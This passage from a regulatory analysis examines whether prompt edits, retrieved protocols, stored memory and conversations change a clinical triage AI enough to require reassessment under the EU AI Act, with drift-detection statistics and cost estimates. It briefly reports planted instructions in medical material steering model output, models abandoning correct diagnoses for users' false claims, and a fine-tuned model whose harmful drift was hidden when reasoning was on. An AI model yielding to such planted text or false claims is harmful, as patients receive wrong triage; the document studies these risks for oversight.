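Newer models can show the same kind of trade-off. Asperger, Weller and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Complications*, used GPT-5.4 to label complications in free-text entries from a German stroke registry. They then rewrote the prompt, adding rules for clinical inference and a dictionary of abbreviations. The share of correct labels that the model found rose from 83.3% to 92.9%, while the share of its labels that were right fell from 95.3% to 91.9%. They measured this on the 1,000 entries they had used to refine the prompt, so the gain may be smaller on new entries.

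Many prompt rewrites achieve little. In *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, Chai and Zomorrodi (2025) tested elaborate prompts with three models on 36 clinical cases. The prompts helped the models choose relevant diagnostic tests but had mixed and sometimes harmful effects on other decisions. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), adding an example or longer guidance made only a small and inconsistent difference to answers about patients' records. A regulator who presumed that every new system prompt was a substantial modification would therefore often be wrong.

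These prompts all differed in content, not only in wording. Evidence on wording alone, which matters for case 1, is weaker. *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) found that the type of prompt explained up to 44% of the variation in small models' scores on a clinical reasoning task, but those prompts asked for different kinds of reasoning. *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction*, a tutorial on mental health notes, warns that even small changes in phrasing can alter how a model applies its criteria. A reworded question could therefore plausibly produce the new order in case 1, but how often this would happen is uncertain.

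### Long conversations

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) showed that models often do worse when a user reveals a request piece by piece. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, the average score was 39% lower than when the user gave all the information at once. The models' best performances fell only slightly, but the gap between their best and worst grew much wider. They tended to guess too early and then fail to recover if the guess was wrong.

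Those models are now old, but later work has found the same problem. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that looking up documents improved the answers, but every retrieval method still did worse in a conversation than with a complete request, and the strongest method's performance dropped the most. One model led another by 5.1 points on complete requests but lost that entire lead in conversation.

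Two clinical studies disagree about how much a simulated consultation changes a model's accuracy. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) turned exam cases into simulated consultations for 15 models. The models were much less accurate than when they read the written case, and their accuracy stopped improving after about 6 to 12 turns. Junior doctors were nearly twice as accurate as the models in matched simulations and needed fewer turns. But in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, which tested six models on 1,273 exam cases, an ordinary consultation changed accuracy by at most six percentage points. The large losses came when the simulated patient reasoned in a biased way. The studies used different models and simulated patients, which may explain the disagreement.

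A patient's mistaken beliefs can matter more than the length of the conversation. In an example from *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), a simulated patient claimed to have "Vorliera syndrome", a disease that does not exist, and within one turn a model replaced its correct diagnosis with the invented one. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), models gave way to a user's wrong medical claim in 7.0% of responses in longer conversations and 2.5% of single responses. The difference between models was far larger. In longer conversations, rates ranged from 0.4% for GPT-OSS-120B to 14.1% for a version of DeepSeek-R1.

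Much of the damage seems to come from the conversation itself. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), models recovered part of their lost accuracy on mathematics problems when the researchers deleted the models' earlier replies from the context. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the loss to misunderstanding between user and model rather than a lack of ability. Both findings favour the view that giving a system inputs is using it, not modifying it. If a nurse can restore the assistant by opening a new session, it makes little sense to say she was using an unassessed product.

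That argument depends on somebody opening a new session. These experiments also cover one problem or patient at a time, so they are only indirect evidence for case 2, where earlier patients affect the ranking of later ones.

### Retrieved documents

Retrieval produced the largest proportional changes. *When Retrieval Hurts* (2026) had a model write reports on chest X-rays, sometimes with earlier reports retrieved to guide it, and scored how well the findings in each new report matched the correct ones, from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.201 from the image alone, 0.402 with relevant earlier reports, and 0.043 when the earlier reports described different findings.

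The model repeated at least one finding from the retrieved material in 91% of reports when that material was relevant and in all of them when it was not. Nearly every report also contained a run of eight or more words copied from the retrieved text. The model could not reliably distinguish documents that applied to the patient from those that did not.

Effects on medical exam questions are smaller. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), adding 16 retrieved passages lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 71.1% to 70.5% and Llama 3.1's from 49.4% to 45.8%. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) used 512 questions on which medical knowledge had changed, so the model's training was out of date. Adding the summary of one relevant paper raised scores by 3 to 16 points out of 100.

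That last result is the closest to the sepsis protocol case, because a current document partly overrode what a model had learned in training. The override was limited, though, and even the best score stayed well below 60. After the hospital uploads its new threshold, the assistant might follow it for some patients and fall back on older guidance for others. The risk grows if the old protocol is still in the store. *Contradictions in Context* (2025) notes that there is little systematic research and no established guideline on how medical systems should handle outdated or conflicting documents.

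Researchers planted instructions in the material that medical models read and found that these can substantially change the output, though the effect varies with the model and its safeguards.

### Ranking the channels

A ranking by size alone would put retrieved documents first. The system prompt moves ahead of them once persistence and reach count as well.

| Channel | Size of effect | Persistence | Reach | View it helps most |
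|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. System prompt | Large for some edits, negligible for others | Until the vendor edits it | Every hospital | Changed behaviour |
| 2. Retrieved documents | Very large, for better or worse | Until someone replaces them | Cases at one hospital where the software retrieves them | Tested in advance |
| 3. Stored memory | Uncertain | Until someone deletes it | One account or one department | Tested in advance, tentatively |
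| 4. Conversation history | Slight to large, depending on the model | Until the session ends | Patients in that session | Inputs as use |
| 5. User input | Uncertain for wording, sometimes large for false claims | One answer, or the rest of the session | Patients the question concerns | Inputs as use |

System prompts give the strongest support to the view that a system has changed if its behaviour has changed. Lee and colleagues' second prompt greatly changed which patients counted as urgent, without any change to the weights. The Finnish results show why that view still needs a threshold for how much the behaviour must change.

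Adding retrieved documents doubled the quality of the X-ray reports when the documents suited the patient and nearly destroyed it when they did not. Knowing that the weights are unchanged, or that someone uploaded a file, does not help predict which will happen. Testing the particular documents on suitable cases might, which favours the view that relies on what the provider tested in advance. The differences between models also favour this view, because a vendor cannot assume that a prompt or document that was safe with one model will be safe with another.

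Stored memory ranks third because it lasts, although the size of its effect in clinical systems is unclear. The *Layered Mutability* pilot suggests that the effect can continue after its cause is gone, but it does not show how far nurses' corrections would shift the triage rankings.

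## Whether anyone can tell that a system has left its assessed range

A legal threshold based on behaviour works only if somebody can tell when a new prompt or document has changed a system's behaviour enough to cross it. The triage vendor needs a record of how the assistant performed when it passed its assessment, and a way to detect departures from that baseline. The earlier examples gave exact error rates for the assistant, such as 9.9%, but nobody could know the rates that precisely in practice.

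### Ordinary variation and real change

A language model's answers vary from run to run, so a test of an AI agent may pass once and fail the next time even though the system has not changed (*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, 2026). The baseline therefore has to be a rate over many cases, such as sensitivity, which here means the share of urgent patients that the assistant marks as urgent.

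Measuring a rate would be simple if the same inputs kept coming back. But every patient brings a new context, so the vendor can only compare this month's patients with last month's, and the average can move even if the assistant hasn't changed. Suppose it recognises 97% of urgent cases among patients under 75 and 87% among older ones. When older patients make up a fifth of the urgent cases, its overall sensitivity is

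0.8 × 97 + 0.2 × 87 = 95%

In a winter when they make up half, the figure falls to 92%.

A fixed set of test cases with agreed answers removes this problem, but each case still needs a context. The system prompt, documents, stored notes and tools stay the same from one patient to the next, so the vendor can copy them and run the cases on the copy. The nurse's wording and the conversation so far keep changing, so the vendor has to sample them from logs or write typical examples. If the vendor runs every case in a fresh session, the tests will miss slow drift over a long night shift, however many cases there are. Somebody therefore has to decide which of these temporary contexts the baseline includes.

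The vendor also has to know how much its results vary when nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measures this with a null test, which compares two samples of answers from one unchanged model. On one set of questions, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points. Results for the unchanged model also varied by up to about 3 points between servers. A vendor that compares two configurations should therefore run them side by side on the same machine.

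### A fall of three points

Take a more accurate assistant than the one in the earlier examples. At its assessment it marked 380 of 400 urgent cases as urgent, a sensitivity of 95%. With a new configuration it marks 368 of another 400, or 92%. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much chance alone would typically move it, is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 400 + 0.92 × 0.08 / 400) ≈ 0.017

or about 1.7 points. The observed fall is 1.72 standard errors, short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. Two samples from an unchanged assistant would differ by at least this much about one time in twelve.

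This result doesn't show that the assistant is unchanged. If its sensitivity really had fallen by three points, a test of this size would detect the fall only about 41% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the usual standard, the vendor would need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.92 × 0.08) / 0.03² ≈ 1,055

urgent cases for each configuration. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents after changes, uses a similar formula but looks only for declines, which would reduce the number to about 830. It also requires a decline to exceed a minimum size that matters in practice. Otherwise a very large test would flag differences too small to affect anyone.

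Running the same cases through both configurations can reduce the number further, because the only informative cases are those that one configuration gets right and the other gets wrong. If d is the share of such cases, the smallest difference that n cases will detect 80% of the time is about

2.8 × √(d / n)

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) applies this formula to a test of 200 questions on which two methods disagreed 35 times. The test could reliably detect only differences of at least 8.3 points. The triage assistant's vendor would need about 440 shared cases to detect a three-point fall if the configurations disagreed on 5% of them. If they disagreed on 12%, the vendor would again need more than 1,000.

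Random variation raises d because even identical configurations sometimes give different answers, as they did in the telephone triage study. The vendor can reduce this noise by running each case several times, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) includes this option in its sample-size formula. But repeating the same cases does not show how the assistant treats other kinds of patient.

### Checking each new protocol

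A test with 1,055 urgent cases is manageable for a system prompt that every hospital shares, but much less practical to repeat each time one hospital uploads a document. Although the software can run the cases quickly, clinicians first have to decide the correct answer for every case the new protocol affects.

A general test set is also poorly suited to a specialised document. If suspected sepsis accounts for 5% of urgent cases, a set of 1,055 contains about 53 such patients. Overall sensitivity would fall by three points only if the assistant's sensitivity for sepsis fell by 60, because

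0.05 × 60 = 3

If sensitivity for sepsis fell from 95% to 80%, the overall figure would drop by less than one point, and the vendor would probably miss it.

The vendor should therefore test a sepsis protocol on sepsis cases. But detecting a three-point fall among those cases still takes 1,055 cases per version, and a hospital that sees 300 sepsis patients a year would need three and a half years to collect them. Detecting a fall from 95% to 80% takes only about 72 cases per version. So a local test of each upload can catch a serious misreading of the protocol, but not a small decline. To catch small declines, the vendor would have to test how well the assistant follows protocols it hasn't seen, using cases from many hospitals, before selling it.

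Research on software testing supports using smaller groups. According to *CASPER* (2026), Ma and colleagues argue that testers of language-model systems should look for declines in "slices", or sets of related cases. A single failure may be chance, and an average over everything can hide a decline in one area. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated a mild decline confined to one topic. A monitor that tracked each topic separately detected it, but one that pooled all topics never did.

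Averages can hide differences between hospitals too, because each hospital's assistant has its own documents and notes. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, found a similar problem in fine-tuning. They ran each of 36 fine-tuning set-ups 59 times, changing only the random choices made during training. In one set-up, most models scored about 0.97 out of 1, but about one in five fell below the required level, and several did little better than guessing. The mean lay between the two groups, where almost no model scored. They also surveyed published descriptions of 300 fine-tuned models, and none reported how often training failed.

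Frozen weights avoid this risk, but the reporting format Choi and colleagues propose would also suit a product installed in many hospitals. It lists the required score, the failure rate users will tolerate, the number of models tested, the number that failed, and an upper bound on the true failure rate. If the vendor tested 59 randomly chosen installations and none failed, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of installations would fail, because 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048. With 20 installations and no failures, the bound would be about 14%.

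### False alarms and drift scores

Checking more often raises the chance of a false alarm. If the vendor ran an independent test each month at the 5% level, an unchanged assistant would have a 46% chance of failing at least once in a year. Li examined a common industry practice of repeating a significance test after every new observation and found that it gave a false alarm in 75% of the data streams where nothing had changed.

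His alternative works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed, with an alarm if the starting stake grows twentyfold. If the claim is true, the bets are at best fair, and the chance of the stake ever growing that much is at most 5%. The vendor can therefore check the results as often as it likes without raising the risk of a false alarm above 5%. A regulator that required continuous monitoring would need to specify a method of this kind, because otherwise conscientious vendors that checked often would have the most false alarms to investigate.

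*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes a more general measure, the Agent Stability Index, for groups of AI agents that work together. It combines 12 metrics, including how similar the agents' answers to equivalent questions are, which tools they choose and how often people have to intervene. The first 20 interactions provide the baseline. A score of 1 means perfectly stable, and the index signals drift when it stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

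Rath calls the rate of human intervention the ultimate indicator of drift, but it carries little weight in the index. It is one of three measures in a group that contributes 0.20 of the total. If nurses who had never overruled the assistant began to overrule every ranking, and the other measures stayed perfect, the index would fall by only

0.20 / 3 ≈ 0.07

to 0.93, and there would be no alarm.

The evidence for the index is also weak. Rath reports that task success fell from 87.3% to 50.6% when agents drifted, but only in simulated workflows. The baseline is wrong for legal purposes, because it uses the first 20 interactions after installation rather than the behaviour that the assessment covered. The index also measures stability, which isn't always desirable, since a new sepsis protocol, for example, is supposed to change the rankings.

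### Changes that a test can miss

Anyone reporting that a test detected no change should also report how large a change it could have missed. Kaplan calls this an equivalence bound. In one of his experiments, he filled a model's context with 100 earlier medical exchanges, some or all containing harmful advice, and found little or no drift in how the model answered questions about its own conduct. The smallest shift the test could reliably detect was 2.5 points for self-interested answers and 11 points for compliance with harmful requests, so a finding of no drift was much stronger for self-interested answers.

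Kaplan also found that a configuration setting can hide a change. He took a small model that can reason in writing before it answers and fine-tuned it on medical advice, three quarters of which was harmful. With reasoning switched on, its answers to the self-interest questions were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice, but it gave the acceptable answer 30 points less often when reasoning was switched off.

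He caused this drift by changing weights, and the questions were about a model's general dispositions, so the result doesn't show that prompts or notes have the same effect. But operators often reduce or disable reasoning to save time and money. If the triage vendor tests the assistant with reasoning on and a busy hospital runs it with reasoning off, the test results may not apply there.

### Automated judges

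Software can compare the assistant's urgency levels with clinicians' answers automatically. It can't do the same for the reasons that the assistant writes, because there is no single correct explanation. Many companies use an AI judge for such text, meaning a language model that scores another system's output against written criteria. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, collect evidence on how far such judges can be relied on:

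- Eight designs of judge were good at spotting facts that someone had added to a clinical note or altered, but when a fact was missing they did hardly better than guessing.
- In an evaluation of advice on children's care, judges asked for a pass or a fail passed 89–100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.
- In an audit of commercial software that writes up consultations, a new instruction to the judge raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

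That last finding also involves an in-context change, one that affected the measuring instrument. If the triage vendor's quality score drops in March, either the assistant has become worse or the judge has become stricter. To tell which, Li has the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of examples that people have already scored. Since the examples never change, a shift in their scores can only come from the judge. Li tested this method on two datasets, neither of them clinical. On the first, it correctly attributed a change in the judge's underlying model in all 60 runs.

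Kaplan argues that an imperfect judge can still detect drift. Mistakes it makes both before and after a change cancel out in the comparison, unless the change falls entirely within the judge's blind spot. In clinical text, omissions may be such a blind spot. If a new prompt led the assistant to stop mentioning that a patient takes blood thinners, the judge's scores might not change at all.

Abou Mrad and colleagues also warn against letting a judge choose the changes it later evaluates. A vendor that tries 50 prompts and keeps the one with the highest score may have selected the prompt whose errors the judge overlooked. They recommend that clinicians compare the old and new versions blind, on sealed cases that nobody used in development. A sealed set loses its value once its results begin to guide revisions.

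One proposal is for clinicians to review a random sample of the outputs that the judge passes after release. For the triage assistant, the sample should include patients it ranked as non-urgent, because the urgent cases it missed would be among them. Many of the studies cited for this proposal are recent preprints. Clinicians are also an imperfect standard. In one audit, three urologists who applied the same guidelines to the same consultations reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful.

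### Update opacity

The nurse may know nothing about a change even when the vendor has measured it. Ferrario and Hatherley call this problem update opacity and describe several causes. The vendor may have kept no record of the change, staff may not have access to the record, or it may be too long and technical to use during a shift.

In their hypothetical example, a provider retrains a stroke triage system after hospitals upgrade their scanners. Overall accuracy improves slightly and the system stays within its assessed range, but it now treats some elderly patients differently. Four days later, a junior doctor who hasn't heard about the update follows the system's recommendation to keep a patient under observation. The patient, who should have gone to a specialist centre, deteriorates. The provider can show that its system stayed within range and the hospital can show that it trained its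 staff when the system arrived, but neither can show that the doctor knew what had changed.

Ferrario and Hatherley propose a disclosure threshold inside the assessed range. Let m(t) be the list of the system's measured results at time t. The provider tells users about a change when

Δ(m(t₀), m(t)) > ε

where t₀ is the date of deployment, Δ measures the distance between the two lists and ε is the threshold. One simple distance adds up the absolute differences. In the earlier example of stored memory, the notes raised overall underrating from 8% to 9%, left overrating at 12%, and raised underrating among elderly patients with a hidden injury from 8% to 28%. The distance is 1 + 0 + 20 = 21 points, so a threshold of 10 would trigger a warning. If the vendor had not measured elderly patients separately, the distance would be 1.

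The triage software could show the warning as a short banner, with a comparison one tap away. This would help with an edited prompt or a new protocol. But the proposal calls for calculating the distance whenever the provider releases an update, and notes build up without a release, so the vendor would have to choose dates for the comparison.

### Versioned runtime state

The assistant can be compared across two dates only if the vendor can recreate it as it was on the earlier one. Nannini and colleagues argue that providers must treat an agent's runtime state (including its tools, its memory and the rules that bind it) as "versioned architecture". The provider would keep old versions of that state so that it could run them again, as programmers do with code. Without those versions, drift can't be told apart from random variation, and a substantial modification becomes "unmeasurable by design".

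Suppose the hospital notices in the fourteenth week that the assistant ranks elderly patients with falls unusually low. If the vendor kept the assistant's stored notes from the first week, it can run the same cases with the old and new notes and compare the results. If it kept only the current notes, it can compare their results with those from an empty memory, but it can't find out when the change happened or whether it came from the notes or from a protocol that the hospital replaced in the meantime.

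This argument underlies their conclusion that a high-risk agent with untraceable drift cannot currently go on the EU market. They reason that the AI Act requires accuracy, robustness, human oversight, logging and monitoring, and that a provider can't show it meets those requirements if it can't detect when its system leaves the assessed range.

The logging rule is the best support for this conclusion. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events relevant for identifying situations that may result in a substantial modification. A vendor whose logs don't show which notes the assistant read would struggle to comply. But the article requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", and it doesn't mention snapshots or the ability to replay an earlier state. The requirement for these is a reasonable inference by Nannini and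 colleagues.

The word "currently" is wrong because, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the duty to keep logs starts with the other high-risk duties, which for the triage assistant means December 2027. Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, before an amendment delayed those duties, but even then the duties were not due to apply until August 2026. The AI Act's logging rule does not yet prevent a vendor from selling such an assistant, although device law might.

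The conclusion also goes too far if it requires vendors to detect every departure. In the 400-case example, a vendor with perfect records could easily miss a fall of three points. It is more defensible to require that vendors be able to detect a change large enough to matter for patients and state how large a change their tests might miss.

Nannini and colleagues cite Rath's work as an empirical demonstration that drift can be measured, but his results are simulated. They acknowledge that researchers have published almost no validated methods for measuring the behaviour of several agents working together. The triage assistant's behaviour is easier to measure because clinicians can check its urgency levels. With these corrections, their argument is persuasive for a vendor that lets the assistant accumulate notes, overwrites the old ones and keeps no logs of what the assistant read. That vendor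 will have little to show a regulator once the duties apply, while a vendor that saves a copy of the notes every week will be in a much better position, even if its assistant drifts just as much.

### A minimum record

Nannini and colleagues recommend versioned snapshots, continuous comparison with the assessed baseline, automatic alerts and a written procedure for deciding whether a change is a substantial modification. For the triage assistant, the record could be fairly small:

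| What the vendor keeps | When it saves a copy | What it can then check |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, model version and settings, including reasoning | At every edit | Whether new wording changed the error rates |
| Protocol documents and search code | At every upload or change | Whether the assistant misreads a new protocol |
| Stored notes | Every week | When a gradual shift began |
| List of tools and what each may do | At every change | Whether the assistant has gained a new ability |
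| The text that entered each context, or a reference to it | At every request | Whether a long conversation or planted text caused an odd ranking |
| Test cases with clinicians' answers, some of them sealed | At the assessment, and again when a protocol changes an answer | Whether performance has left the assessed range |

A vendor that uses an AI judge should also keep the judge's model version, its instructions, and a set of examples that clinicians have scored.

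The vendor should set the limits that trigger a review before it sees any results. A review could begin when:

- sensitivity on the fixed test set falls by at least three points and the fall is statistically significant;
- sensitivity for any listed group, such as patients over 75 or those with suspected sepsis, drops below its own limit;
- the prompt, documents or tools no longer match a configuration that the assessment covered;
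- clinicians who check a random sample of low-ranked patients find more urgent cases than expected over several months.

For the last of these, Abou Mrad and colleagues point to cumulative-sum charts, which hospitals already use to monitor surgeons' results. In its simplest form, the chart adds up the differences between the observed and expected numbers of errors. If clinicians expect five missed cases in each monthly sample and find eight, one month's result may look like chance, but after five such months the total is 15 above expectation. The FDA's discussion paper suggests similar reviews of samples by clinicians, though Lenz notes that the agency is still asking for advice on how large samples should be in clinical studies of these devices.

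Privacy law limits how much of this record the vendor can keep. Nannini and colleagues describe February 2026 guidance from the Spanish data protection authority that requires strict retention periods for an agent's memory and a way for people to have their data erased. A weekly copy of every note could preserve details that the hospital must delete. The vendor can reduce the conflict by having the assistant write notes that don't identify patients, such as "nurse moved a minor fall down the list". The vendor would still need to remove identifying details from the logs of each context, or delete those logs after a fixed period and lose the ability to replay older cases.

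## Who would have to reassess the system, and what it would cost

When a vendor can show from its records that the triage assistant has left its assessed range, someone has to carry out and pay for a new conformity assessment. Under the AI Act, that is usually whoever made the change. This rule works well when an engineer rewrites a system prompt, but badly in several of the other cases.

### Article 25

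Article 25(1) makes a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on the system.
- It substantially modifies the system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The new provider takes on all of a provider's duties, including technical documentation and monitoring. When the vendor edits its own system prompt, it remains the provider and has to arrange any new assessment.

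If someone else modifies the system, the original provider stops being the provider of that specific system but must help the new provider. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, specifies that this help includes, where relevant, enough technical documentation to assess compliance, a description of the system's known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access for testing. These duties do not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The triage vendor could hardly rely on that exception, because its assistant was high-risk from the start.

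Schnurr points out that the Act does not appear to require the new provider to tell the original one about the modification. A hospital could therefore take over the vendor's role without the vendor knowing, and the vendor would keep sending updates for a system that was legally no longer its own.

### The hospital, the nurse and the letter's author

Suppose the new sepsis protocol counts as a change to the system, the vendor's assessment did not cover it, and the assistant misreads the new threshold. The hospital has then substantially modified the assistant and become its provider. The hospital's clinicians can judge whether a ranking is right, but the hospital has no test set, no technical documentation and no experience certifying software.

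The hospital can ask the vendor for help, but the vendor built the assistant on another firm's model and may know little about that model. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank's software and compliance teams on a similar problem. They turned the Act's requirements into a checklist for the provider of a recruitment system that uses another company's model without further training. They found that such a provider may struggle to get the technical information it needs to demonstrate compliance, and the hospital would be one step further from the model's developer.

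Suppose the vendor sends every hospital a new system prompt a month later. At this hospital, the vendor is now a third party altering another provider's system, so if the new prompt is a substantial modification, the vendor becomes the provider again. The role could pass back and forth several times a year, and a court would need the exact date of each change to determine who was responsible for a patient's injury.

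A nurse works under the hospital's authority, so the hospital would answer for what she types. If an unusual question from her could modify the assistant, the hospital might become its provider during the first shift. Vendors would then rarely remain responsible for products in use, which would defeat the purpose of assessing products before sale.

Part of the argument for treating inputs as use is that otherwise whoever wrote the planted text would become a provider too. The 2026 amendment makes this even more absurd, because if the writer came forward, the vendor would have to describe the assistant's known failure modes to the person who had just exploited one, and provide access for testing. Nobody would carry out the assessment if the writer stayed anonymous.

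With stored memory, no one person is a plausible modifier. Article 25 transfers the provider's duties only when a third party makes the change, so the most sensible reading is that the vendor remains the provider and must reassess the assistant.

That reading would also fit the protocol if the vendor built the document store for hospitals to fill. Hacker and Holweg argue that responsibility for a modified general-purpose model should grow with the extent of the customisation. They rank prompting and retrieval near the bottom of their scale, which would usually spare the hospital most of the responsibility. But the X-ray experiment with retrieved reports showed that the extent of a customisation is a poor guide to its effects, so a hospital that loads an unsuitable document should not escape responsibility just because uploading it was easy.

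The Commission also plans guidelines on responsibilities along the AI value chain, according to a list on IPEX, the information exchange of the EU's parliaments. These need to be consistent with its guidelines on substantial modification, because a broad definition of modification is much more harmful if it also turns users into providers.

### What a new assessment involves

For most of the high-risk uses that the AI Act lists by name, the provider assesses its own system. The Act's term for this is internal control, and it has three steps:

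1. The provider checks that its quality management system, the written procedures by which it designs, tests and monitors its products, meets the Act's requirements.
2. It examines the technical documentation to decide whether the AI system meets the high-risk requirements.
3. It checks that the design process and the plan for monitoring after sale match the documentation.

The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the system or its documents, and registers the system in an EU database. No outsider has to approve the results first. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems currently involve a notified body, as the European Parliament and Council explain in the amendment's recitals.

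The triage assistant may need an outside assessor anyway if it counts as a medical device. Under the 2026 amendment, a system that falls under both a listed use and a product law, such as the Medical Device Regulation, follows the product law's procedure. That procedure generally requires assessment by a notified body for medical devices above the lowest risk class, and the notified body must also consider the AI Act's requirements.

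This could change soon, because the European Parliament was due to vote in December 2026 on the proposed revision of device law, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026).

A new assessment need not start from nothing, given the *Blue Guide*'s rule on unaffected tests and documents. When the triage vendor edits its system prompt, it can probably keep these:

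- the tests of logins and access rights;
- the description of how it chose the underlying model;
- the usability tests of the screen, if the layout is the same.

Whoever reassesses the system would have to repeat the accuracy tests, including those for older patients, and retest whether the assistant resists planted instructions. If the edit leads the assistant to rate many more patients as urgent, they should also check whether nurses still examine the list critically.

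The rule helps the vendor more than it helps the hospital, because the vendor knows which tests it ran and which parts of the software each one covered. A hospital that has just become a provider has to get that information before it can leave anything out of the reassessment.

### Official estimates

The best-known cost figures date from 2021, when the AI Act was still a proposal. A study for the Commission estimated that compliance would cost about €30,000 a year for an average AI product, or roughly 17% of the investment, according to DataGuidance. The Commission's impact assessment left out the cost of a quality management system. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reported that Commission staff said most companies making AI systems already had one.

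The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, included that cost and estimated that a small business with one high-risk product would pay up to €400,000. CEPS (2021), the research institute whose study supplied the original numbers, objected that this was too high. It had estimated €193,000 to €330,000 for an entirely new quality management system, plus further costs.

The Commission's reason for leaving out this cost may hold for vendors, but it does not hold for a deployer that becomes a provider. A hospital has procedures for treating patients safely but probably none for designing and certifying software, so uploading one document could expose it to the largest cost under discussion.

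Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes to the Commission a more recent estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system. It applies to systems already covered by product safety and quality management rules. Like the older estimates, it covers bringing a whole system into compliance, so it is little help in estimating the cost of a reassessment after one edit.

The European Commission's *Cost-savings* (2025), a staff working document that accompanies the proposed revision of device law, gives cost figures for single changes to medical devices. A notified body charges on average €17,500 (range €10,000 to €25,000) to review a change to a quality management system, and €52,500 (range €25,000 to €80,000) to review a change to a device's technical documentation. The Commission applies the higher fee to product certificates, which cover class III devices (the highest-risk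 group) and some implants.

Current device law puts software like the triage assistant in class III if the decisions it informs could cause death or irreversible harm. A vendor would presumably argue for a lower class because a nurse makes the final decision.

### Twelve edits a year

Suppose the vendor edits its system prompt once a month. If k is the number of edits that need a review and F is the fee for each, the yearly cost in fees is

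k × F

The three views give different values of k. The strict version of the view that inputs are use gives a k of zero. If every change in behaviour makes a new system, and every edit changes behaviour at least slightly, k is 12. Suppose only four of the edits count under a version limited to large and lasting changes. Suppose also that a plan tested in advance covers ten of the 12 edits, leaving two, and that reviewing the plan costs as much as reviewing one change.

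Under internal control, the vendor pays no outside fee, but its staff still have to update the documents and sign a new declaration. The last column is based on an assumed five days of work at €600 a day, or €3,000 per reassessment.

| View | Reviews a year | At €17,500 each | At €52,500 each | Internal control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs are use, strict version | 0 | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Changed behaviour, every edit counts | 12 | €210,000 | €630,000 | €36,000 |
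| Changed behaviour, large and lasting changes only | 4 | €70,000 | €210,000 | €12,000 |
| Tested in advance, first year | 3 | €52,500 | €157,500 | €9,000 |
| Tested in advance, later years | 2 | €35,000 | €105,000 | €6,000 |

The table leaves out the cost of testing each edit because a careful vendor would test every edit under any of the views. The vendor can also reuse the same test cases and answers every month until a protocol changes.

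Only the first row has no reviews, and that depends on treating the system prompt as an input rather than as part of the system. Anyone who accepts that the prompt is part of the system has to decide which edits affect compliance, and will probably face costs like those in the lower rows.

Who does the assessment matters almost as much as which view is chosen. Reassessing the assistant after every edit costs €36,000 under internal control, about what a notified body would charge for two reviews. Cost is therefore a fairly weak argument against a strict rule when providers assess their own systems. A stronger objection is that a provider who signs twelve declarations a year that nobody checks may soon treat them as a formality.

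The European Commission is less optimistic. It estimates that predetermined change control plans, which the proposed revision would introduce into EU device law, would save about 30% of these fees after the cost of preparing and reviewing the plans. For the vendor, that would mean €147,000 or €441,000 a year. The 30% is an average for all manufacturers, many of whose changes would not qualify, so a vendor that mainly rewords prompts might do better.

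Notified bodies dispute the Commission's calculations. In Team-NB's *The EU Commission says this will save €2.1 billion*, their association reports that all 50 of them together earned about €475 million in 2024. The Commission expects change plans alone to save €477.6 million a year. If that is 30% of the fees for changes, the total would be

€477.6 million / 0.3 ≈ €1.6 billion

or more than three times what notified bodies earned from all their work. The Commission based its count on the certificates it expects once manufacturers have finished moving to the newer device rules, which explains some of the gap but probably not all of it. Team-NB has an interest here, because its members receive the fees, but the arithmetic supports its objection.

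The error may be in the number of changes, which the Commission took from industry and experts. It based the fee range on data from notified bodies as well as industry, so the €17,500 in the table is more reliable than the projected savings. The Commission also assumed that manufacturers submit between zero and five changes a year for each quality certificate, depending on their size. A vendor that submitted twelve would be far outside that range.

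The burden grows much faster when hospitals are the modifiers. Suppose 40 hospitals use the assistant and a national health authority issues a new sepsis guideline. All 40 upload it in the same month and become providers. If each needs a new quality management system at the low estimate of €193,000 and one review at €17,500, the total is

40 × €210,500 ≈ €8.4 million

Nearly all of that money would pay for 40 organisations to repeat the same work. If the vendor remained responsible, it could test the guideline once and pay for one review, though each hospital should still check that the assistant retrieves the document correctly from its own store.

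### How the rule changes what vendors do

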